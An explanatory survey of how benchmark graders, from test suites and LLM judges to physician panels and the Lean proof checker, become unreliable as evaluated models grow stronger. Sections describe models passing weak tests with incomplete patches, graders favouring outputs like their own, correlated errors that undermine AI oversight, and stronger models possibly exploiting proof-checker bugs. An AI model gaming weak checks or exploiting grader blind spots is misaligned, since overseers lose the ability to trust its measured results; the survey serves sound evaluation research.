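The share of passing patches that maintainers would merge is the most direct test of whether passes have come to mean less. Before adjusting for reviewer noise, this share was between about a third and a half, depending on the model. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) reports the same result as a rejection rate of half to two-thirds.

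From the two averages in the table, the gap for GPT-5 alone works out to about 39 points (5 × 24.2 − 4 × 20.6), nearly twice the average for the four Claude models. Maintainers would merge a little under 30% of GPT-5's passing patches and a little over 40% of the Claude models'. GPT-5 passed 61 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 63, so a difference in strength is unlikely to explain the larger gap. METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse.

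Each model has only 30 to 63 passing patches, so its share is uncertain by 12 to 18 points either way, which is too imprecise to show a modest decline from one model to the next.

Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* takes a more pessimistic view of the same data. It predicted each model's merge rate from the other four, and a flat line did better than a rising one. If merge rates stayed flat while pass rates doubled, the share of bad passes grew. But the flat line's typical error was 10 points and the rising line's was 11, a tiny difference for five data points. The analysis also didn't test the obvious alternative, that merge rates are a fixed fraction of pass rates.

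### Noisy reviewers and changed conditions

The size of the gap is better established than its growth, but it depends on the 68% baseline, which comes from 47 patches and has a standard error of about 7 points. The gap would be about 20 points if the true baseline were 61%, and about 27 points if it were 75%. METR's standard errors don't account for this uncertainty.

The maintainers didn't know where each patch came from, but they could sometimes have guessed. The human patches were already part of the projects, and AI-written code often has a recognisable style. If the maintainers recognised some human patches and accepted them for that reason, the baseline is too high and the true gap is smaller.

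The conditions also differed from ordinary code review. The maintainers had no automated checks to run, which probably made faults harder to spot, and they were told to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor can respond to comments and try again. METR ruled out the possibility that maintainers became harsher or more lenient after seeing several patches for the same task.

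The audit was also out of date almost immediately. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* notes that the audit left out newer models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking.

### Stricter tests on the same benchmark

Another way to audit a test suite is to write better tests and rerun the old patches, which removes disagreements about style. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write plausible but wrong patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and then to write new tests to catch them. One task required patches to convert a password to text before using it. The original test tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion had passed.

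The new tests rejected 19.8% of the passing patches from the 30 leading coding agents (2,184 of 11,041). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. The tests rejected between 16% and 21% of passes from each of the four top-ranked agents, about the same as for the whole group. The share of bad passes therefore doesn't seem to rise with the score, although the 30 agents' scores are too close together to show much of a trend.

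The stricter tests are sometimes wrong too. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) checked by hand, with help from language-model agents, 60 patches the tests had rejected and 30 they had accepted. Three of the accepted patches were wrong, and eight of the rejected ones were correct. If the same proportion of all rejected patches were correct, the share of bad passes would be about 17% instead of 20%.

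OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks. The best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Experienced engineers and AI agents examined the tasks that an automated filter had flagged, and OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Some tests check for details that the task never mentions, so they reject correct solutions, while others check too little and accept incomplete ones. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark.

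A model that passes 80% of such a benchmark must pass at least a third of the broken tasks, even if it solves every sound one. It may have submitted incomplete fixes that weak tests accepted, or guessed or memorised the unstated requirements. In either case, the last part of the rise to 80% is poor evidence of better programming.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) examined whether benchmark gains carried over to ordinary work. New models scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro than the ones they replaced, but the share of patches merged did not rise significantly for developers who switched. Across five upgrades, it changed by −0.9 points, with a 95% interval from −1.9 to +0.2. The benchmark gains could still reflect real improvement. Before the upgrades, projects had closed only about 4% of the developers' patches without merging them, so the share had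 little room to rise. Developers may also have given the better models harder work.

### Language-model graders

A test suite runs the same checks on every patch, whereas a language-model grader can also respond to how an answer is written. Four benchmarks illustrate how much developers publish about the accuracy of such graders:

- GDPval, from Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, is OpenAI's test of professional work in 44 occupations. The grader chooses between a model's work and a human professional's.
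- PaperBench, from Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, asks AI agents to replicate machine-learning papers. The grader checks each attempt against a detailed rubric.
- ElephantBench, from Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, asks about facts on which sources disagree. A complete answer gives every verified account, and the grader has those accounts as references.
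- EuroExec, from Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), in *EuroExec*, consists of business decisions set in Europe. The grader scores answers with a general rubric and a checklist written for each question.

| Benchmark and grader | Evaluated models in the validation | Sample | Reference verdicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, GPT-5 | GPT-4o, o4-mini, o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 | 208 tasks | Professionals comparing unlabelled work | 65.7% agreement on average, highest for weaker models |
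| PaperBench, o3-mini | None identified | Partial replications of five papers | Manual grading with the rubric | F1 score of 0.83, with no breakdown by evaluated model |
| ElephantBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 | Number of answers not reported | Three graduate annotators | 90.1% to 93.4% agreement on each model |
| EuroExec, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Mistral Large | 413 questions, six answers each | Two experts per answer | Same ranking as the experts, but more widely spread scores |

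**GDPval.** The grader agrees with experts less often on stronger models partly because those comparisons are closer. If a model nearly always loses to the professional, a grader that always picks the professional will nearly always agree with the experts. Such a grader would agree with them much less often on Claude Opus 4.1, whose work the experts rated as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. The experts' agreement with one another averaged 70.8% and also fell for stronger models, so it is a fairer standard than a fixed target. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the grader came closest to this standard on models from other companies and did worse on capable OpenAI models. They suggest that the grader, itself an OpenAI model, favours output like its own. Its accuracy therefore seems to depend on the evaluated model's developer as well as its strength.

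**ElephantBench.** The grader ranked all four models correctly and overstated their shares of complete answers by only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points. The overstatement was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was grading its own answers. The high agreement isn't surprising, because matching a short answer to known accounts is an easy form of grading. The annotators found 35% to 44% of the models' answers complete, a range too narrow to show whether the grader's error changes with model strength. Pan and colleagues went on to grade 32 models, the weakest of which gave complete answers to only 1.4% of questions. They were extrapolating mostly to weaker models.

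**EuroExec.** Here the judge's error did vary with the strength of the evaluated model:

| Model | Rubric score, experts | Rubric score, judge | Checklist, experts (%) | Checklist, judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9 | 61.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4 | 51.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5 | 39.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9 | 34.5 |
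| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8 | 27.2 |

On the 1-to-5 rubric, the judge scored the three best models too high and the other three too low. On the checklist, it scored every model too low, though only barely for the best one. In both cases, it exaggerated the gap between the strongest and weakest models.

These figures allow a small test of whether a correction fitted to weaker models carries over to the strongest one. Suppose experts had graded only the five weaker models, and an evaluator had fitted a straight line to those results to correct the judge's scores for Claude Fable 5. On the rubric, the corrected score would be 4.24, much closer to the experts' 4.14 than the judge's original 4.54 was. On the checklist, with the same judge, models and questions, the correction would give about 65%, further from the experts' 61.9% than the judge's original 61.0% was.

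The experts aren't a perfect standard either. The correlation between two experts' rubric scores for the same answers was only 0.29, and evaluating each set of six answers took about five hours. The judge's rankings agreed with individual experts' rankings more than the experts' rankings agreed with one another. Arnal and colleagues attribute this to the judge's more widely spread scores. But they measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which depends only on order, so a stretched scale can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps tired or cautious experts gave too many middling scores, in which case the judge exaggerated the differences between answers less than it seems.

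In PaperBench, Starace and colleagues report that their automated judge was 83% accurate overall on replications that people had written from scratch or adapted from the original researchers' code. They then used it to grade attempts by six models, whose average scores ranged from 2.6% to 21.0%. The lowest score shows that the validation figure can't simply carry over to the models' attempts. If the judge's errors had been equally common on met and unmet requirements, it would have accepted about 17% of the unmet ones, and no model could have scored much below 17%. Its errors on the weakest attempts must therefore have been rarer or of a different kind. One likely reason is that many failures needed no judgment, because an attempt with no script to run its experiments got zero automatically on most types of requirement.

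### Who checked again

None of these four papers reports a second validation of its grader on later models. For GDPval and EuroExec, this doesn't affect the published rankings, because experts graded every model and the automated grader was supplementary. But anyone who scores a newer model with either grader alone relies on the first validation. ElephantBench's validation covers four of its 32 models, and PaperBench applied one validation to every model it tested.

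The coding benchmarks have had more rechecks, mostly by people who didn't build them. These rechecks came late. When OpenAI published its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the best models already passed four-fifths of the tasks. Checking a test suite takes comparatively little work, because new tests can run on thousands of old patches. By contrast, a single GDPval comparison took an expert over an hour, and EuroExec used more than 4,000 hours of expert time for six models.

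Repeating such a study with newer models is costly, and Arnal and colleagues warn that it also becomes harder as an organisation loses access to the original experts, because a new group would produce different numbers. If the judge then disagreed with the new experts more than it had with the original ones, the cause could be either the new models or the new experts.

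## When experts can no longer supply the reference verdict

An organisation with enough money and the right experts still can't revalidate a grader unless those experts can tell which outputs are right. That gets harder as the evaluated model approaches or passes their ability.

Experts can often judge work they couldn't have produced, so their verdicts don't become worthless as soon as a model outperforms them. But a small rate of expert error matters more as the model improves. Suppose experts judge both correct and incorrect outputs with 95% accuracy, and the grader they are checking is perfect. Its measured performance would look like this:

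| Outputs that are really correct | Agreement with experts | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% | 97% | 93% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% | 68% |
| 98% | 95% | 99.9% | 28% |

For the best model, experts reject 6.8% of the outputs, and nearly three-quarters of those rejections are mistakes. The perfect grader accepts the wrongly rejected outputs, and the validation counts each one as a false acceptance. So where the reference verdicts are doubtful, the rising sensitivity and falling specificity that Zhou and colleagues found are not enough by themselves to show that a grader has got worse.

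### Physicians and HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests models on health conversations. GPT-4.1 grades each response by deciding which criteria on a list it meets. To validate this grader, OpenAI collected 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 34 widely shared criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, report that the grader had an F1 score of 0.709 against the physicians, averaged over "met" and "not met". The physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme.

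The grader therefore did about as well as a physician, but the physicians themselves split on 22.5% of cases, where a case is one response judged on one criterion. Two people who each passed a random 77% of cases, the physicians' overall rate, would have split on about 35%. Nearly every case had just two physicians, so when they split, any verdict from the grader contradicts one of them, and even an ideal grader could match only about 89% of the individual verdicts.

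Resolving disagreements between physicians raises this ceiling. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, two physicians had an F1 score of 0.756 against each other on 911 items, but 0.858 and 0.898 against the adjudicated verdicts. Part of that increase is presumably built in, because the adjudicated verdicts drew on the physicians' own.

Physicians mostly agree about clearly good and clearly bad responses but disagree about borderline ones. If a stronger model's remaining faults are mostly borderline, physicians will disagree most about the cases that matter for testing the grader. Models may already be close to that point in medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which physicians preferred a language model's answers to clinicians' on most of the qualities assessed.

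Later users have checked the grader again, but on the old responses. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the validation on 3,000 of the original cases and got 0.707, almost the same as before. It then used the grader, with unchanged settings, on 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. The repeat is good evidence that the grader hadn't changed, but it doesn't show how well the grader works on Google's summaries. Also, 85% of the criteria applied to those summaries were each written for a single conversation, and the physicians' validation didn't include criteria of that type.

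### Safety researchers and TASTE

Experts disagree more where they have no accepted standard. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher felt strongly confident about after the discussion and scored at least two points apart.

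Scores from other researchers implied the same choice 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, made that choice 60% of the time. The other 18 scored too close to 50% to rule out guessing.

With 92 pairs, the score of a model with no skill would typically vary by about 5 points around 50%, and the luckiest of 19 such models would be expected to reach about 60%. Fable 5's result may still be more than luck, because its score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned more. It improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

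The human figure of 77% measures agreement, not accuracy. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and all the researchers are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. Each researcher is then right about 87% of the time, since 0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77, and a perfect judge would match their labels only about 87% of the time. A grader that matched the labels 77% of the time could be right on anywhere from about 64% to 90% of pairs, depending on how many of its disagreements are with wrong labels.

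So a grader that often disagrees with experts may be more accurate than they are, but only if it doesn't disagree too often. Under these assumptions, it would have to match the labels at least 73% of the time to have any chance of being more accurate than the researchers. Fable 5 matched the labels 60% of the time, so it could be right on at most 73% of pairs.

The argument fails if the researchers share mistaken beliefs, because they would then agree while being wrong. This is a real possibility, as it was with the crowd workers who rated translations, because all ten researchers came from either one fellowship programme or one research centre.

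Some of the models' errors can be detected without deciding whose taste is better. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability of preferring one by up to 25 percentage points. Order doesn't affect quality, so at least one of the two probabilities must be wrong. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points, but on only 18 pairs.

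### What a proof checker certifies

Some graders need no expert verdict on each output. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, normally by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs. Its kernel, a small program, applies the same fixed rules to every step, whether a student or a frontier model wrote it and however persuasive the writing is.

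On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Anthropic's Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than any referee could read. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified it as correct.

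Most of the work behind that certificate was mechanical. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof, which several independently written checkers accepted. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that one checker went through 1,484,729 declarations without finding an error. The proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms.

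A proof checker doesn't test whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice that mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally limited the exponents to multiples of four, Lean would correctly accept a proof of a weaker theorem that Fermat himself could prove.

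For the Riemann hypothesis, this risk was small. Loeffler and Stoll had already described a formal statement for Mathlib in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), and experts had vetted it, so nobody could have adapted the wording to suit Claude's proof. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched this statement exactly. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Sutherland also found that all 8,322 Mathlib files were identical to the official copies, which rules out a hidden change to the definitions.

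Other results leave people with more to read. Xena counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code and finds that in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed it did. The company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, but a person would have to read around 5,600 lines of definitions to check the statement it proved. Xena had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest definitions.

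Even a proof checker can be less reliable on stronger models, because they are better at finding bugs in software, including the checker. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, though Breitner had seen no AI agent exploit one without being asked to. In response, Breitner wrote a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem. The communities used it on Alpöge's proof.

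The certificate also covers only correctness. Lean can't grade an explanation, and mathematicians knew that the theorem was true before they could explain why. Two days after the release, Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems, still depended on thirteen unproved hypotheses.

### What can replace the expert's verdict

Most graded work has no formal statement to check. The best substitute for a simple expert verdict then depends on why experts disagree. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and used a language model to sort the causes:

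| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far proposals answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

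**More expert time** should help with misreadings and gaps in knowledge. The schedule in *TASTE* gave researchers only about 10 minutes for each proposal, including discussion, and a commenter on the LessWrong post about the study doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. But discussion alone didn't increase researchers' agreement with colleagues outside the discussion, which was 53% before it and 49% after. Only the judgments that researchers felt strongly confident about after discussion had clearly higher agreement, at 68%.

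In HealthBench, giving physicians better information might reduce disagreement more than giving them extra time. They split on 28% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, and on about 13% otherwise. They didn't split more often when the medical question had no settled answer. Even if supplying the missing details eliminated the gap between 28% and 13%, physicians would still disagree on about one case in eight. Some of that remaining disagreement may arise because individual physicians are inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same borderline biopsy again repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time.

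**Experts aided by models** already do some of this work. Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks of the Riemann proof with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Using it this way is fairly safe because anyone can repeat the checks, and the result doesn't depend on Claude's opinion. In Nie and colleagues' procedure, a model lists possible errors in a proof, which also gives experts specific claims to examine.

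Asking a model which research proposal is better is risky because the expert may adopt the model's view. If the model resembles the grader, the expert and the grader will then agree more often, even if neither has become more accurate. Evaluators could reduce this risk by having experts record a verdict before they get any help. The model could then point to a passage, source or calculation without recommending a verdict, and the evaluators could examine every verdict that an expert changes.

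Later outcomes can settle disagreements about what will happen. If experts disagree about whether a technique will generalise, someone can run the experiment. A grader that predicted the result was right, even if most of the experts were wrong. Baig and colleagues cite earlier studies that measure research judgment by experimental results.

Outcomes take time to observe, and some of them still reflect human preferences. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what the same fields published in 2026. The models fell well short of the human researchers. But this test rewards predicting what people will work on, so an excellent idea that nobody pursued would score badly.

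When experts disagree because they give novelty different weight, more time or evidence won't settle the matter, but evaluators can still make narrower claims. They can report that a grader predicts the preferences of a named group of experts, without claiming that those preferences are right. They can report the grader's accuracy separately for cases where experts agree and cases where they disagree, as long as nobody applies the accuracy on agreed cases to disputed ones. They can also have the same experts judge human work without knowing its origin, as METR did when maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches. This gives the model's score a human baseline, even if the experts' standard is too harsh or inconsistent to show how good the work is.

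## Signs that a grader has left its calibrated range

Reference verdicts take effort to collect and are sometimes doubtful, so evaluators want some warning that a grader needs checking again. The most trustworthy warnings require labels. Others require only the grader's own verdicts but are easier to misread.

### Labels on the new model's outputs

The most direct sign is lower specificity on the new model's outputs, meaning that the grader rejects a smaller share of the wrong ones. To measure this, experts label a random sample, and evaluators count how many of the wrong outputs the grader rejected. Most of the effort goes into finding wrong outputs. If a grader's specificity has fallen from 80% at validation to 60%, evaluators need roughly 30 wrong outputs for a good chance of detecting the drop. To find that many, experts must label about 100 outputs if the model is right 70% of the time,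 and about 1,500 if it is right 98% of the time. Reviewing only the outputs that the grader rejected would not help, because the errors it missed are among those it accepted.

A fall in specificity as models improve is a misleading sign when the experts are wrong, because even a perfect grader then appears to lose specificity. Youden's J is a weaker warning than specificity because a rise in sensitivity can offset the fall.

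### Planted errors

An evaluator can test a grader without searching for wrong outputs by putting a known mistake into a correct output and checking whether the grader rejects it. The grader must also grade the original output, because a grader that rejects everything would catch every planted mistake.

Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, tested four open models as graders on worked solutions to school-level mathematics problems. Some solutions were intact, some lacked a required step, and some contained an invented supporting fact. The graders had to say whether the answer followed. They rejected these shares:

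| Grader | Intact | Step deleted | Fact invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 3.3% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 2.0% | 4.7% | 29.3% |

The graders passed 78% to 99% of the solutions with a deleted step, and the largest still passed 95%. Qwen2.5-3B accepted nearly everything, so its result is weak evidence about missing steps in particular. Gemma-4-26B's result is more informative because it rejected 29% of the invented facts. A general tendency to accept solutions therefore can't explain why it missed the deleted steps.

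Madiraju points out that the graders had to judge whether the answer followed, not whether every step was present. A reader can often fill in a missing step, so passing such a solution may be reasonable. The test also had no solutions with plain arithmetic mistakes. Including some would have shown whether the smaller graders could reject anything. The largest model tested had 26 billion parameters, so current frontier graders may do better.

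Other studies also find that graders overlook omissions. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), graders caught most of the false findings planted in radiology reports but undercounted missing findings when a report lacked more than one. In the trivia experiments of *Judging the Judges*, two of the better graders caught nearly all answers that named the wrong person or thing, but at most about a third of the incomplete ones.

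A high catch rate on planted errors is reassuring only if those errors resemble the new model's own mistakes. When an evaluator edits one line of a finished solution, the later lines still depend on the original, and the grader can detect the inconsistency. A strong model often reasons consistently from its mistake to the end, so a grader could catch almost every planted error and still miss most of the model's real ones.

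*Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that every automated peer-review system it tested did worse on real mistakes in papers than on contradictions that a language model had planted. Planted errors can look realistic and still be too uniform. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators took 84% of model-written faulty programs for students' work and found them more plausible than the students' own. But two types of bug made up over two-thirds of the model's errors, while 28% of the students' programs fitted none of the named categories.

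Evaluators who already have some real errors can measure how well artificial errors match them. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) cut off a model's reasoning just before its first wrong step, generated 10,000 artificial errors for that point, and found that they nearly always included the real one. This check works for short, exact steps, but a flawed argument in an essay will rarely recur word for word.

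A more realistic method is to introduce a mistake into one step and have the strong model continue from there, so that the rest of the solution agrees with the mistake. Evaluators can also reuse real errors that experts have found in strong models' work. Any error the grader misses reveals a weakness, but catching them all shows only that it can detect the kinds of error in the test.

### Scores near the maximum

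A grader that gives almost everything high scores may no longer be separating good outputs from bad. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had three judges rate 2,800 explanations of why a request had been denied. An exact check determined whether each explanation was valid, meaning that changing the facts it named would reverse the decision. For correctness, the judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. A valid explanation outscored an invalid one only 56% to 62% of the time, counting ties as half, where guessing would give 50%.

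The problem was largely caused by the wording of the question. When the judges rated whether the change would reverse the decision, one of them scored 96% on the same measure. Bunched scores can therefore be a sign of bad instructions as well as of a grader judging work beyond its ability.

Scores bunched near the top can also be correct. In *Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 was given the official marking rubrics while it answered questions from Brazilian examinations for judges. Four automated graders gave these answers an average of 9.96 out of 10, as good graders should. To check whether high scores reflect good answers or a grader that misses flaws, an evaluator can mix in answers with known flaws and see whether they score lower. There seems to be no published test of how much bunching should count as a warning, or of whether it increases before a grader's accuracy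 falls.

### Verdicts that change with the order

If a grader prefers answer A when it comes first and answer B when B comes first, at least one of those verdicts is wrong. Checking for this takes one extra call per comparison and no labels.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested how consistently 13 models graded answers to 650 questions. In the easy set, six models of very different ability answered each question. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers, so their quality was closer. The graders were inconsistent about three times as often on the hard set, and even the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. More consistent graders also tended to do better on two benchmarks with labelled answers (rank correlations of 0.80 and 0.89).

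The check is more useful for choosing a grader than for detecting that one has left its calibrated range. Comparisons between two strong models are often close, so reversals would become more common even if the grader were as good as before. Human annotators had the same trouble on complex tasks, where they were inconsistent on a third of pairs. An evaluator should compare the new reversal rate with the rate on older answers that were equally close in quality.

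A grader's measured position bias also depends on the statistic used. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the share of wins for the first answer departed from 50%. Across 21 graders, the gap ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B, and frontier models generally did well. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) counted how often a grader reversed its verdict on a pair when the answer order was swapped, and found that GPT-5.2 did so on 55.6% of pairs in one set of long outputs. The average can miss such reversals completely, because a grader that favours the first answer on half of the pairs and the second on the other half has no average bias. Ties affect the reversal rate, because a grader that always declares a tie never reverses itself. *mimeo* (2026) notes that the consistency expected by chance depends on how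 often a grader uses ties.

Consistency also doesn't guarantee agreement with people. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges compare 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers that users had already voted on. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most consistent, at 89%, but Claude Haiku 4.5, which was 83% consistent, agreed with the users more.

### Disagreement between graders

When two graders give opposite accept-or-reject verdicts on the same output, exactly one is wrong. Their error rates therefore add up to at least their rate of disagreement. Two graders that are each 95% accurate can disagree on at most 10% of outputs. If they disagree on 20% of a new model's outputs, at least one of them is now wrong on 10% or more. An evaluator can establish this without labeling any outputs, but can't tell from this alone which grader is failing.

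Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, extends the logic to graders that choose answer A, answer B or a tie. The method checks, for every possible mix of correct verdicts, whether both graders could meet a required standard. If no mix allows it, at least one grader has failed. The paper illustrates this with verdicts from GPT-4 and from a group of researchers on 25 comparisons, and concludes that they can't both be right more than half the time on each type of verdict. The published counts don't support that conclusion, because both could meet the standard if A was better in 7 comparisons, B in 13 and neither in 5. This error in the example doesn't affect the logic. An earlier paper, *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024), reports that Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo disagreed enough about another model's arithmetic to set off a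 similar alarm.

The argument assumes that each output has one correct verdict. On borderline work, graders may disagree more simply because there is no clear answer.

### Why agreement is weak reassurance

When graders disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but they can also agree because they share a mistake. Agreement among many graders would still be strong evidence if their errors were independent. Several studies have measured how far those errors are from independent.

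Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the reference verdict. If k graders' errors have an average correlation of r, they carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent ones. Here r was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent graders of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

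Better graders can still share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each was 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open models. The three frontier models all made the same error 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. Using a different type of grader may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language-model judges repeated 55.8% of 92 errors that a specialised decision model had made on HealthBench, against a baseline of 27.5%.

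Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend across a wider range of models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy on multiple-choice questions, then compared each model's mistakes with those of other developers' models in its group. Better models agree more by chance, since two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. The researchers therefore measured only the overlap beyond what accuracy explains, and counted different wrong answers as disagreement. This overlap still grew with accuracy.

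They also found that graders give higher scores to models that make mistakes similar to the grader's own, even after accounting for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B judged Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate. If models keep becoming more alike, a new model could get a higher score partly because it resembles its grader.

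Errors in the answer key could account for some of the growing overlap between graders' errors. Suppose two graders make independent mistakes on 4% of yes-or-no items and the key is wrong on another 4% or so. Each grader would seem about 92% accurate, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.46, even though their real errors were uncorrelated. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors hardly changed the correlation, but they tested this on the weaker judges, whose own mistakes far outnumber a few errors in the key.

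Close agreement among graders doesn't show that their grades are correct. In Magis-Bench, four graders ranked 23 models in nearly the same order, with a Kendall's W of 0.984, where 1 means identical rankings. The models' average scores ran from 1.8 to 7.0 out of 10, and that wide spread makes them easier to rank, but W is still 0.89 among the top five. The graders clearly respond to the same things, but no human examiner marked the answers, and Pires and colleagues acknowledge that the graders could all be rewarding formality or missing the same errors of legal doctrine. This is plausible, since *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that automatic grades for a Polish legal examination differed substantially from human ones, though with older models.

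Han and Kim did have human verdicts, and their results were very different. They ranked nine chatbot systems by each judge's verdicts and by users' votes. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but only 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna. Haiku and Flash-Lite each matched the users on 22 of the 23 pairs of systems with a clear favourite, and both got the same pair wrong, so checking one against the other caught no mistakes. Checking either against Luna removed most of Luna's mistakes, but left a conclusion for only eight pairs. Without the users' votes, no one could have told which of these checks had removed mistakes and which had not.

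The two studies don't contradict each other. The Magis-Bench graders had official rubrics, while Han and Kim's judges had no marking scheme. User votes also record preferences, not correctness, and each pair of answers had only one vote. This may be why, in an analysis that Han and Kim cite, users agreed with the judges on only 60.6% of the comparisons where all twelve judges were unanimous.

When disagreement between two graders is used as an alarm, it makes sense to pair a frontier grader with a very different one, even a weaker one. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of just 0.07 between frontier and small open models. This pairing will cause more false alarms, because many of the disagreements will come from the weaker grader's mistakes.

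### The grader's own attempt

*No Free Labels* showed that a grader is more likely to misjudge other models' answers to a question it can't answer itself. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared tasks and similarly found that graders were generally more accurate on those that models solved more often.

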